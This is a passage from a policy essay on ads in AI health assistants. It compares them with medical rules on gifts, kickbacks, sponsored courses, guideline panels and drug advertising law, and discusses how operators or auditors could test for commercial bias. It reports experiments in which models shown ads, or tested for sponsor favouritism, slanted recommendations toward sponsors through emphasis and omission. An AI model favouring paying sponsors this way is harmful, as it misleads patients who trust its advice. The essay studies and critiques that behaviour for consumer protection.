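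An operator may instead want to show that its ads have no effect. A small test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence of this, because it would probably have missed a modest effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 3.7 points as practically none, then showed that the effect of the "AI-generated" label fell within that limit. If an operator set the limit at two points and started from a 35% share, it would need about 9,700 independent answers in each arm. That is a large sample for a university department but easy to collect for a company whose assistant answers millions of health questions a day.

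### Who could run the tests

The operator is in the best position to run a paired test because it can remove an ad without changing anything else, see what text reached the model, and switch ads off for a random group of real users. But it also has the most to lose from a bad result, so its findings would be more credible if it published the design before the test and let outsiders analyse the raw answers from all its tests, including those with unfavourable results.

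Independent researchers can already test models through developer interfaces, as Omar, Wu and their colleagues did. This shows how a model responds to an ad that the researchers put in its context, but not whether the consumer product puts one there. For that, an outside auditor would need

- a way to turn off ads, sponsor instructions and paid sources one at a time;
- a record of everything the model received before each answer;
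- a fixed version of the product for the length of the test;
- the destinations of links and any commissions attached to them;
- permission to ask thousands of questions from accounts that the operator cannot pick out.

The last item prevents an operator from giving auditors a version with less commercial influence than everyone else gets. Operators should share system prompts and commission rates with auditors in confidence, even though they will object that these are trade secrets. A hospital that buys an assistant could require this access in its contract. Members of the public can't negotiate such terms, and the rules on advertising and medicine should settle whether a regulator demands access on their behalf.

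Users can run a crude version of this test themselves if an assistant lets them turn ads off, as ChatGPT's free plan does. But someone who asked 20 questions with ads on and 20 with ads off would have only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting even a shift as large as the one Omar and colleagues found. A consumer organisation that collected answers from several thousand volunteers would have a much better chance, provided the volunteers asked about many different medical conditions.

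## Limits, bans and separation in medicine, and how they would apply to assistants

Disclosure leaves a payment in place, so the patient has to allow for its influence. Medicine also has rules that limit payments, ban them, or separate the people who bring in money from those who give advice. Operators could adopt versions of most of these rules without waiting for a law, though some fit an assistant much better than others.

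| Rule in medicine | Risk it addresses | Closest counterpart for an assistant | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on gifts and sales visits | Doctors favour companies that feed and visit them | No ad text in the model's context | Outside services and web pages bring in ads of their own |
| Ban on paying for prescriptions or referrals | Money decides the treatment | No fee that depends on the recommendation, and equal access to outside providers | Commissions are normal in online retail |
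| Independence of accredited courses | Sponsors choose what doctors learn | No sponsor influence on sources or instructions, and no ad between question and answer | Advertisers value the wait |
| No ads beside articles on the same product | The ad borrows the article's authority | No drug ads beside questions about treatment | Advertisers want these placements most |
| Exclusion of conflicted experts from guideline panels | A few people's interests shape advice to many patients | No revenue targets for staff who work on health answers | Most staff gain from revenue anyway |

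### Gifts and sales visits

In 2009, an Institute of Medicine committee recommended that teaching hospitals bar staff and students from accepting anything of material value from drug and device companies. It made narrow exceptions, such as fair pay for real expert work under a written contract. Sales representatives could visit only by invitation, and doctors would give free samples only to patients who could not otherwise afford the drug. The committee asked doctors elsewhere to follow similar rules, but it had no power to make anyone comply.

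Some states limit drug companies' gifts to doctors by law. Minnesota has capped each company's gifts at $50 a year per practitioner since the 1990s, and Vermont has banned most gifts, including meals, since 2009. The voluntary code of PhRMA, the industry's trade association, has barred branded pens, mugs and restaurant meals from sales representatives since 2009. It still allows a modest lunch in the doctor's office alongside a presentation, which is the kind of payment companies make most often.

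The best evidence for strict limits comes from Larkin and colleagues, who found that hospital policies changed prescribing mainly where they restricted both gifts and sales representatives' access to doctors and specified how to enforce the rules. Caps on gifts, like Minnesota's, have less support, because Carey and colleagues found that payments of $20 or less had much the same effect on prescribing as payments overall.

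The limit on visits is the part of these policies worth copying for assistants, since a model can't accept lunch. The equivalent is to keep ads out of the text the model receives. Showing fewer or shorter ads might achieve little, since a single labelled ad was enough to shift recommendations in the drug experiment by Omar and colleagues. An operator can enforce a ban on ads more reliably than a hospital can enforce rules on lunches, because it can log all the text the model receives.

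Promotion from third parties is harder to keep out of what an assistant reads. Search results and outside services may contain unlabelled ads, and software can remove only the ads it recognises. A user may also show the assistant an ad and ask whether the drug is any good, and refusing to read it would be unhelpful. A better rule might be to give the model an independent source, such as the drug's official label, whenever it reads an ad, though someone would have to test whether this removes the slant from its answers.

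### Payment for prescriptions and referrals

The Anti-Kickback Statute, under which prosecutors charged Practice Fusion, applies both to those who offer or pay money and to those who ask for or accept it. It covers payments for referrals, prescriptions and recommendations, as long as a federal health programme may pay for the treatment. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Courts have held that a payment can break the law if even one of its purposes was to win referrals, so doing some real work for the money is not a complete defence. Regulators have defined safe harbours for some payments, such as fair pay to genuine employees.

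It is hard to measure how many kickbacks the statute prevents, and the Practice Fusion case showed how long a scheme can run before prosecutors act. The statute also doesn't stop companies from buying doctors millions of lunches a year, and it generally doesn't cover payments tied only to privately insured patients, though some states have their own laws.

For an assistant, the equivalent rule would forbid any fee that depends on what it recommends. US law may already forbid some of these fees. The health department's inspector general has long treated marketing as more suspect when the marketer earns a share of sales, deals directly with patients or is in a position of trust. A health assistant that earned a commission on every Medicare prescription it sent to a partner pharmacy could meet all three descriptions. An ad sold per view carries less of this risk because the fee is the same whether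 or not anyone gets the drug. The federal anti-kickback statute doesn't cover supplements and other things people buy with their own money, so operators would need their own rule for those.

US health law also has a model for equal access to outside providers. A doctor who refers a Medicare patient for a CT or MRI scan within the doctor's own practice must usually supply a written list of other nearby places that offer it. A hospital arranging home care must list the agencies available to the patient and say which ones it has a financial interest in.

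A list alone may not change much if the patient already has a referral. An assistant could do better by showing outside clinics and pharmacies on the same screen as the operator's own, with no option preselected and the same number of steps for each. But many clinics have no booking system that an assistant can connect to, so some options would still require a phone call.

### Courses for doctors

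Most American doctors have to take continuing education courses to keep their licences. The Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME) accredits the organisations that run these courses, and its current standards on independence took effect in 2022. Companies that make or sell products for patients can't be accredited providers and, with a few exceptions, their employees can't control a course's content. Drug companies may still fund courses, but the provider must choose the topics, speakers and materials itself. Everyone who controls content must declare any financial ties from the past two years to companies that make or sell products for patients, and the provider must deal with any relevant ones.

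The standards also separate marketing from teaching. At a live event, companies cannot promote products in the teaching room within 30 minutes of an accredited session. Online, doctors must be able to take the course without watching or clicking through a product ad.

Ads on an AI reference tool's loading screen seem to conflict with that last rule if the same search earns the doctor course credit. EBSCO, which sells a rival tool, notes that a recent *JAMA* article discussed ads shown beside information that can earn credit, a practice EBSCO thought had ended years ago. Whether any tool breaks the standards depends on details such as whether the doctor claims the credit in a separate, ad-free step.

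There is stronger evidence that company-sponsored teaching affects prescribing than that the remedy works. One study in the review by Spurling and colleagues found that trainees who attended a company's meeting prescribed its drug more often, whether or not it suited the patient. A course provider that hopes for another grant next year still has a reason to choose topics the sponsor will like. The 2009 committee wanted a new way of funding courses, free of industry influence, but medicine has not yet adopted one.

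An assistant's operator could follow the same principles by letting sponsors pay for the service but not choose its sources, write its instructions or suggest which questions to test. It could also show no ads during the few seconds a user waits for an answer. That would cost the operator money, because advertisers can be most confident then that the user is looking at the screen.

### Ads beside articles on the same product

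Medical journals have long carried drug ads, so their editors had to decide where the ads could go. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors calls it best practice not to sell ads "intended to be juxtaposed with editorial content on the same product", as quoted by EBSCO. A reader who finds an ad for a statin opposite a trial of that statin may trust the ad more because of the trial, or wonder whether the journal published the trial to sell the ad. The rule is voluntary and is based more on editors' judgement than on measured effects.

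The case for such a rule is stronger for an assistant than for a printed journal. In a journal, someone has to arrange for an ad to sit beside a particular article. An assistant's ad system matches ads to questions automatically, so it will tend to show a drug ad beside a related question unless someone prevents it. Google's test of drug ads appears to allow this, because Schwartz describes them as standard text and shopping ads, which advertisers normally aim at particular searches.

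Copying the journals' wording would leave a large gap, though, because an ad for one statin could still appear beside an answer about another, or about cholesterol in general. To close that gap, a rule for assistants would have to keep drug ads away from answers to all questions about symptoms, diagnosis and treatment. The operator would then depend on software to recognise those questions. If the software caught 95% of them, ads could still appear beside the answers to 50,000 of every million such questions.

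### Who writes the guideline

The panels that write clinical guidelines advise thousands of doctors at once, so a biased panel can do more harm than a single biased doctor. The 2009 committee recommended that panels take no direct industry funding and generally exclude people with conflicts of interest. If a panel could not find enough experts without conflicts, the committee said it should publish an account of its search, appoint a chair without a conflict and keep conflicted members to a small minority. Those members would not draft or vote on recommendations that affected their interests.

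The evidence that conflicts of interest distort guidelines is inconclusive. In a systematic review for the *BMJ*, Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020) found that guidelines with conflicted authors were about 26% more likely to favour the product, but the confidence interval ran from 7% less likely to 69% more likely. Excluding people with conflicts also means losing expertise, because those who know a treatment best have often worked with its maker.

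A system prompt for health questions resembles a clinical guideline because one document shapes advice to a very large number of people. Under an equivalent rule, the staff who write that prompt, choose the sources and decide what counts as a good answer would have no revenue targets or sales bonuses. Those with shares would still gain from higher revenue, as most staff at a technology company do. The committee's fallback would help here. Outside clinicians could hold the majority on a board that approves changes to health answers, and the advertising department would have no vote.

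The physicians who help OpenAI develop its marking schemes also need checking for industry ties. If those who practise in the United States are like their colleagues, about two-thirds have received something from a drug or device company within a few years. That need not disqualify them, but an operator can look up each one in Open Payments and avoid asking a cardiologist who consults for a statin maker to grade answers about statins.

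### What a drug ad has to tell people

Drug ads beside an assistant's answers would also have to follow advertising law. Under US law, a company may not sell a prescription drug if its ads leave out certain information. Public Citizen, which petitioned the FDA in July 2026 to ban consumer drug ads altogether, sets out the current requirements:

- The ad must give the drug's generic name in type at least half as large as the brand name.
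- It must summarise the drug's side effects, its effectiveness and who should not take it.
- It must strike a fair balance, which means it can't describe the benefits in more depth than the risks.
- On television and radio, it must state the main risks clearly and neutrally. Since a 2023 amendment, this means plain language, legible text and no distracting music or pictures.

The FDA rarely approves ads in advance. Companies usually submit an ad when it first appears, and the agency can then object by letter, require a correction or go to court.

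These rules have made ads include risks, but the ads are still not very informative. The petition cites a study of 97 ads from 2018 in which none gave figures for the drug's risks and only a quarter gave figures for its benefits, since the FDA requires neither. Another study looked at television ads from before the 2023 amendment and found that every ad had distracting visuals, such as dancing actors, during the safety information.

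Fair balance is harder to define for a conversation than for an ad with fixed text. If a sponsored assistant answers "does it work?" with the benefits and leaves the risks for a later question, many users will leave before they see the risks. Each answer that promotes the drug would therefore have to balance the two. A company also cannot submit answers for review before the model has written them, but it could submit the model's instructions, sources and test results.

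In the United States, ads that name a drug without saying what it is for, known as reminder ads, can leave out the risks. According to Public Citizen, Canada allows no other kind of prescription drug ad to the public. But when a brand name appears below an assistant's answer about depression, the reader can clearly infer from the conversation what the drug is for. It is unclear how the FDA would treat this. In March, *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion* (Eglovitch, 2026) quoted a former FDA project manager who said the agency had issued no guideline on using AI in drug promotion.

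### The FDA's crackdown

In September 2025, the FDA announced a crackdown on deceptive drug advertising. Rijo (2026) reports in *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%* that the agency sent drug companies 296 letters about their promotional material over the next thirteen months or so, including 212 warning letters, the more serious kind. Public Citizen counts only 40 warning letters between 2017 and 2023.

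About 98% of the new warning letters concerned digital promotion, and 201 concerned brand websites. These figures come from the Video Advertising Bureau, a trade group for television companies, which has an interest in drawing attention to problems online. They are still relevant because an assistant may retrieve a brand website and repeat a claim that the FDA considers misleading before the company corrects it. The FDA publishes its warning letters, so an operator could exclude or flag the pages they cite with little effort.

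The agency has also begun to scrutinise the overall impression an ad leaves more closely, according to Life Science Leader's *Beyond The Fine Print*. This approach suits assistants well, because the models that Wu and colleagues tested favoured sponsors mainly through emphasis and omission.

It is too early to say how much the letters have achieved. Television drug ads have grown longer, which may mean that companies now spend more time on risks, but Rijo points out that most of the increase came before the crackdown. Public Citizen objects that a letter arrives only after patients have seen the ad.

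The FDA also plans to require broadcast drug ads to include all the relevant risks. Since 1997, television ads have been able to give only the main risks and refer viewers to a website or telephone number for the rest. The FDA has classed the new rule as "economically significant", according to Coats (2026), in *FDA Prepares An 'Economically Significant' Change for Radio*. Specialists quoted in *Experts*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, expect the extra airtime to cost so much that the rule would amount to a ban in practice. They also warn that longer ads could be harder to understand.

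History supports the first prediction, since broadcast drug ads were very rare when a similar requirement applied before 1997. Public Citizen estimates that spending on consumer drug advertising rose from about $1.3 billion in 1998 to $8 billion in 2024, though some other estimates are higher.

As Public Citizen describes it, the rule would apply to radio and television, not to text ads beside an AI answer, so it could push more drug advertising towards assistants. The Video Advertising Bureau estimates that drug companies' digital ad spending rose by 21% in 2025, while their television spending fell by 4%.

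### The petition for a ban

Public Citizen argues that no set of rules can fix consumer drug advertising. In its view, emotional appeals are part of how the ads work, most people cannot weigh medical risks even when given the figures, and the FDA can't keep up with social media posts and personalised messages written by AI. It also cites a study of the 73 most heavily advertised drugs, in which about 71% of television spending went to drugs with little added benefit over existing treatments.

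The last point is the most relevant to assistants. A drug that is clearly better than its rivals needs less advertising, so ads will often promote one of several equivalent options, and models seem easiest to sway when options are equivalent. The evidence that all such advertising harms patients is less convincing. The petition barely discusses research like Shapiro's, which found benefits from antidepressant ads, and it cites Kravitz's trial as evidence of overprescribing without mentioning that patients' requests also reduced undertreatment.

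Its claim that monitoring is impossible also seems too strong. A regulator with access to an assistant could ask it thousands of test questions and estimate how often its answers mislead, even though nobody could read every personalised message.

The FDA may also lack the power to do what the petition asks. The law it relies on sets out what drug ads, including television ads, must contain, so a court could reasonably conclude that Congress expected such ads to remain legal. A ban from Congress would avoid this problem. *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again* (Zywicki, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and others have introduced a bill to ban drug ads in all media.

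### Deceptive ads for everything else

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regulates most other health advertising in the United States, including ads for supplements, over-the-counter drugs and clinics. The law it enforces forbids deceptive practices, meaning statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Advertisers also need good scientific evidence for health claims.

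Wu and colleagues argue that some of the behaviour they tested in assistants could break this law, including failing to disclose a sponsor and hiding a price to avoid an unfavourable comparison. The nearest precedent is probably a 2020 case against LendEDU, a loan comparison website that presented its rankings as objective while companies paid for their positions. Wu and colleagues also note that the FTC has condemned repeated prompts that wear people down, which could apply to an assistant that keeps returning to a sponsor's product after the user has said no.

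The law is weaker against an answer that discloses the sponsor and contains no false statement but dwells on the rivals' side effects. The FTC would have to show that the overall impression misled people. It would have an easier case against an operator that had falsely promised that ads do not influence its answers, because the promise itself could be deceptive and a paired test could supply the evidence. Company policies that seem like public relations may therefore have some legal force.

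### The European ban

The European Union prohibits advertising prescription drugs to the public. Its medicines directive of 2001 defines advertising as any activity designed to promote the prescription, supply, sale or consumption of a medicine. Companies may advertise most over-the-counter drugs if they present them objectively and without exaggeration. They may also support vaccination campaigns that the authorities have approved.

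The ban's effects are hard to measure because most member states never had such advertising to compare with. Public Citizen says there is no evidence that people suffer in countries with bans. That is weak reassurance, since few researchers have looked, and any benefit that antidepressant ads bring in America would be missing in Europe. Ads can also reach people in countries that ban them. Public Citizen cites a study of three drugs advertised on American channels that Canadians could watch, and reports that Canadian use rose for one of them, a bowel drug that both countries later withdrew over heart risks.

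The ban clearly covers a labelled ad for a prescription drug shown by an assistant, and very probably covers a sponsored answer that recommends one. Hiding the payment would not make it legal. The ban may also cover some unpaid promotion. In the *Damgaard* case of 2009, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information from a third party can be advertising even if the third party acts entirely independently of the manufacturer. The test is whether the aim is to promote the medicine, so an honest answer to a patient's question should fall outside the ban.

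A drug company's own chatbot would be in a more difficult position. In 2011 the same court allowed a manufacturer to publish the official leaflet on its website for people who went looking for it, but only if it reproduced the leaflet faithfully. Selecting or rewriting the information could turn it into advertising, and a chatbot that rewords the leaflet for every visitor seems to be rewriting it.

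### When the model words the claim

Drug advertising law assumes that a company wrote the ad or paid an agency to write it. This is only partly true in a Google test that Schwartz (2026) describes in *Google Ads AI-Generated Summaries Above & Within Search Ads*, where AI writes a summary above a group of sponsored results and another below each ad's description. Schwartz does not say whether the test included drug ads. If it did, a manufacturer could supply a properly balanced ad, and Google's AI could write a summary above it that kept the benefits and dropped the risks.

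US law might not hold anyone in particular responsible for that mistake. The FDA's advertising requirements apply to material that a drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor issues or causes someone to issue. A manufacturer that knew Google rewrote its ads might have caused the summary, but it could argue that it had no control over the wording. The FTC might be able to act against Google, although the FDA normally regulates prescription drug ads. The simplest safeguard is not to let a model reword drug ads.

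A regional court in Munich has held Google responsible for its AI Overviews, ruling that the summaries are Google's own statements, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams, drawing connections that none of the cited sources made. The court issued a temporary injunction and rejected the argument that users could check the links for themselves. Google said it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

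By the same reasoning, an operator would be responsible for a false claim about a drug even if the manufacturer's page was accurate. But the case concerned damage to two companies' reputations and depended on the statements being untrue. Most of the slanted answers in the experiments contained nothing false, so the ruling would not help a patient who ended up with the more expensive of two equivalent tablets.

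When a drug physically harms a patient, liability depends partly on whether a doctor was involved. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, an American drug company usually meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (2026) examines how this applies to AI. The doctrine may also protect the developer of software that advises a doctor, although some scholars doubt that a doctor can act as an intermediary without being able to see how the software reached its advice.

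The learned intermediary doctrine, which lets drug manufacturers meet their duty to warn patients by warning doctors, is harder to justify if the assistant talks directly to the patient. The doctor may hear only that the patient wants a certain drug, and for a supplement there is no doctor at all. In 1999 New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let manufacturers rely fully on the doctrine when they advertise to patients. Public Citizen goes further, arguing that the doctrine encourages companies to advertise by shielding them from the consequences.

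### Bills and lawsuits in 2026

American lawmakers have been busy with chatbots. State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills about them this year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The measures closest to health advertising still leave most of the problem untouched:

- A bill in Congress would ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro (2026), in *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*, describes it). An operator that used the data to choose ads on its own service might not be selling it.
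- Pennsylvania's lawmakers passed a bill in October that requires disclosure when AI-made material misleads consumers about the nature, origin or authenticity of what an ad is selling, according to MediaPost's *Pennsylvania Passes Bill Requiring Disclosure Of Misleading AI In Ads* (2026). An accurate but one-sided answer would probably fall outside it.
- Pennsylvania also sued the chatbot company Character.AI in May. The lawyer Becker, in *States Confront Oversight of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down*, presents this as part of a trend in which states lead and the FDA stays on the sidelines.

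The FDA may have more authority than it uses. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that OpenAI cannot avoid medical device rules just by stating that its health product does not diagnose or screen for disease. Device regulation would let the FDA ask for evidence that an assistant is safe for its intended use, including tests with ads shown beside the answers. It would not by itself stop the operator from selling those ads.

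### Lost revenue and free access

Critics of tighter rules reasonably worry about access. Ads pay for free assistants, and people who cannot afford a subscription often struggle to see a doctor. If restrictions pushed the best models behind a paywall, those people might get worse advice from a weaker model, which could matter more than a small bias towards one brand of antihistamine.

The revenue a company would lose depends on the rule. Keeping ads out of the assistant's context costs little, and OpenAI says it already does this while selling ads. Removing ads from health questions would cost more, but health makes up only a little over 5% of ChatGPT's messages by OpenAI's count. The company would lose about 5% of its ad revenue if every message earned the same, or about 14% if health messages earned three times as much as others. These are rough assumptions, but they suggest that a general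 assistant could drop health ads and remain free.

The worry is more serious for a service that depends on drug ads, though such a service could still sell untargeted ads or charge hospitals. A rule that applied to every operator would also burden companies less than a voluntary one, because none would lose advertisers to a less careful rival.

### Useful information

Restrictions can also keep people from learning about treatments that would help them. The research on antidepressant and statin ads suggests that some people start a useful treatment because an ad prompted them to see a doctor. Zywicki argues that requiring longer lists of risks would fill ads with confusing jargon and leave patients with less usable information. This is a fair criticism of the planned FDA rule, since adding warnings does not always help people understand the risks.

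Under separation rules, an assistant could still name a drug, explain what it does and say when it is the best choice, using labels, trials and guidelines. The user would lose only the sponsor's account of it. A television viewer may have no better source at hand than an advertisement, whereas someone using an assistant has already asked a question, which the assistant can answer well from these sources.

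The objection is stronger in one case. An ad can tell people about a treatment they would never have thought to ask about, and a model trained on older text may lack information about a drug that came out last month. The remedy is to update the model's sources quickly rather than rely on sponsors, who have good reason to provide information about their own new drugs but no reason to mention competitors' drugs.

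### Free speech

In the United States, any legal ban on drug ads in assistants would face a First Amendment challenge. In 1976, in the case that Zywicki relies on, the Supreme Court struck down a Virginia ban on advertising prescription drug prices and extended constitutional protection to commercial speech. Under a test the Court set out in 1980, the government may ban misleading ads, but it may restrict truthful ads for legal products only if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.

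Public Citizen replies that drug ads are inherently misleading, that a ban would serve informed decisions and lower spending, and that weaker measures have failed. It also says patients can now find reliable information elsewhere, which was much harder in 1997. The first argument is hard to defend when an ad is accurate. The Supreme Court has been sceptical of arguments like the others. In 2002 it rejected a ban on advertising compounded drugs, which pharmacists mix to order, and was not persuaded by the concern that ads would lead patients to ask for drugs they did not need. In 2011 it struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing.

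Narrower rules would probably do better in court. The government has long punished kickbacks, because it may regulate a payment even when the payment results in speech. A law against charging for recommendations could be defended on the same grounds. A rule that kept drug ads away from treatment questions would be more open to legal challenge, although its supporters could point out that the advertiser remains free to reach the same person elsewhere. Courts are most lenient towards laws that require factual disclosures, but ordinary labels are among the weakest protections available.

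The First Amendment, however, restricts governments, not companies. An operator can refuse drug ads, keep advertising out of its model's context and give its health team no revenue targets, and no advertiser could overturn those choices on free speech grounds. Customers could also require all of these measures by contract, including a hospital system or insurer buying an assistant for a million patients, or a public health programme spending its own money.
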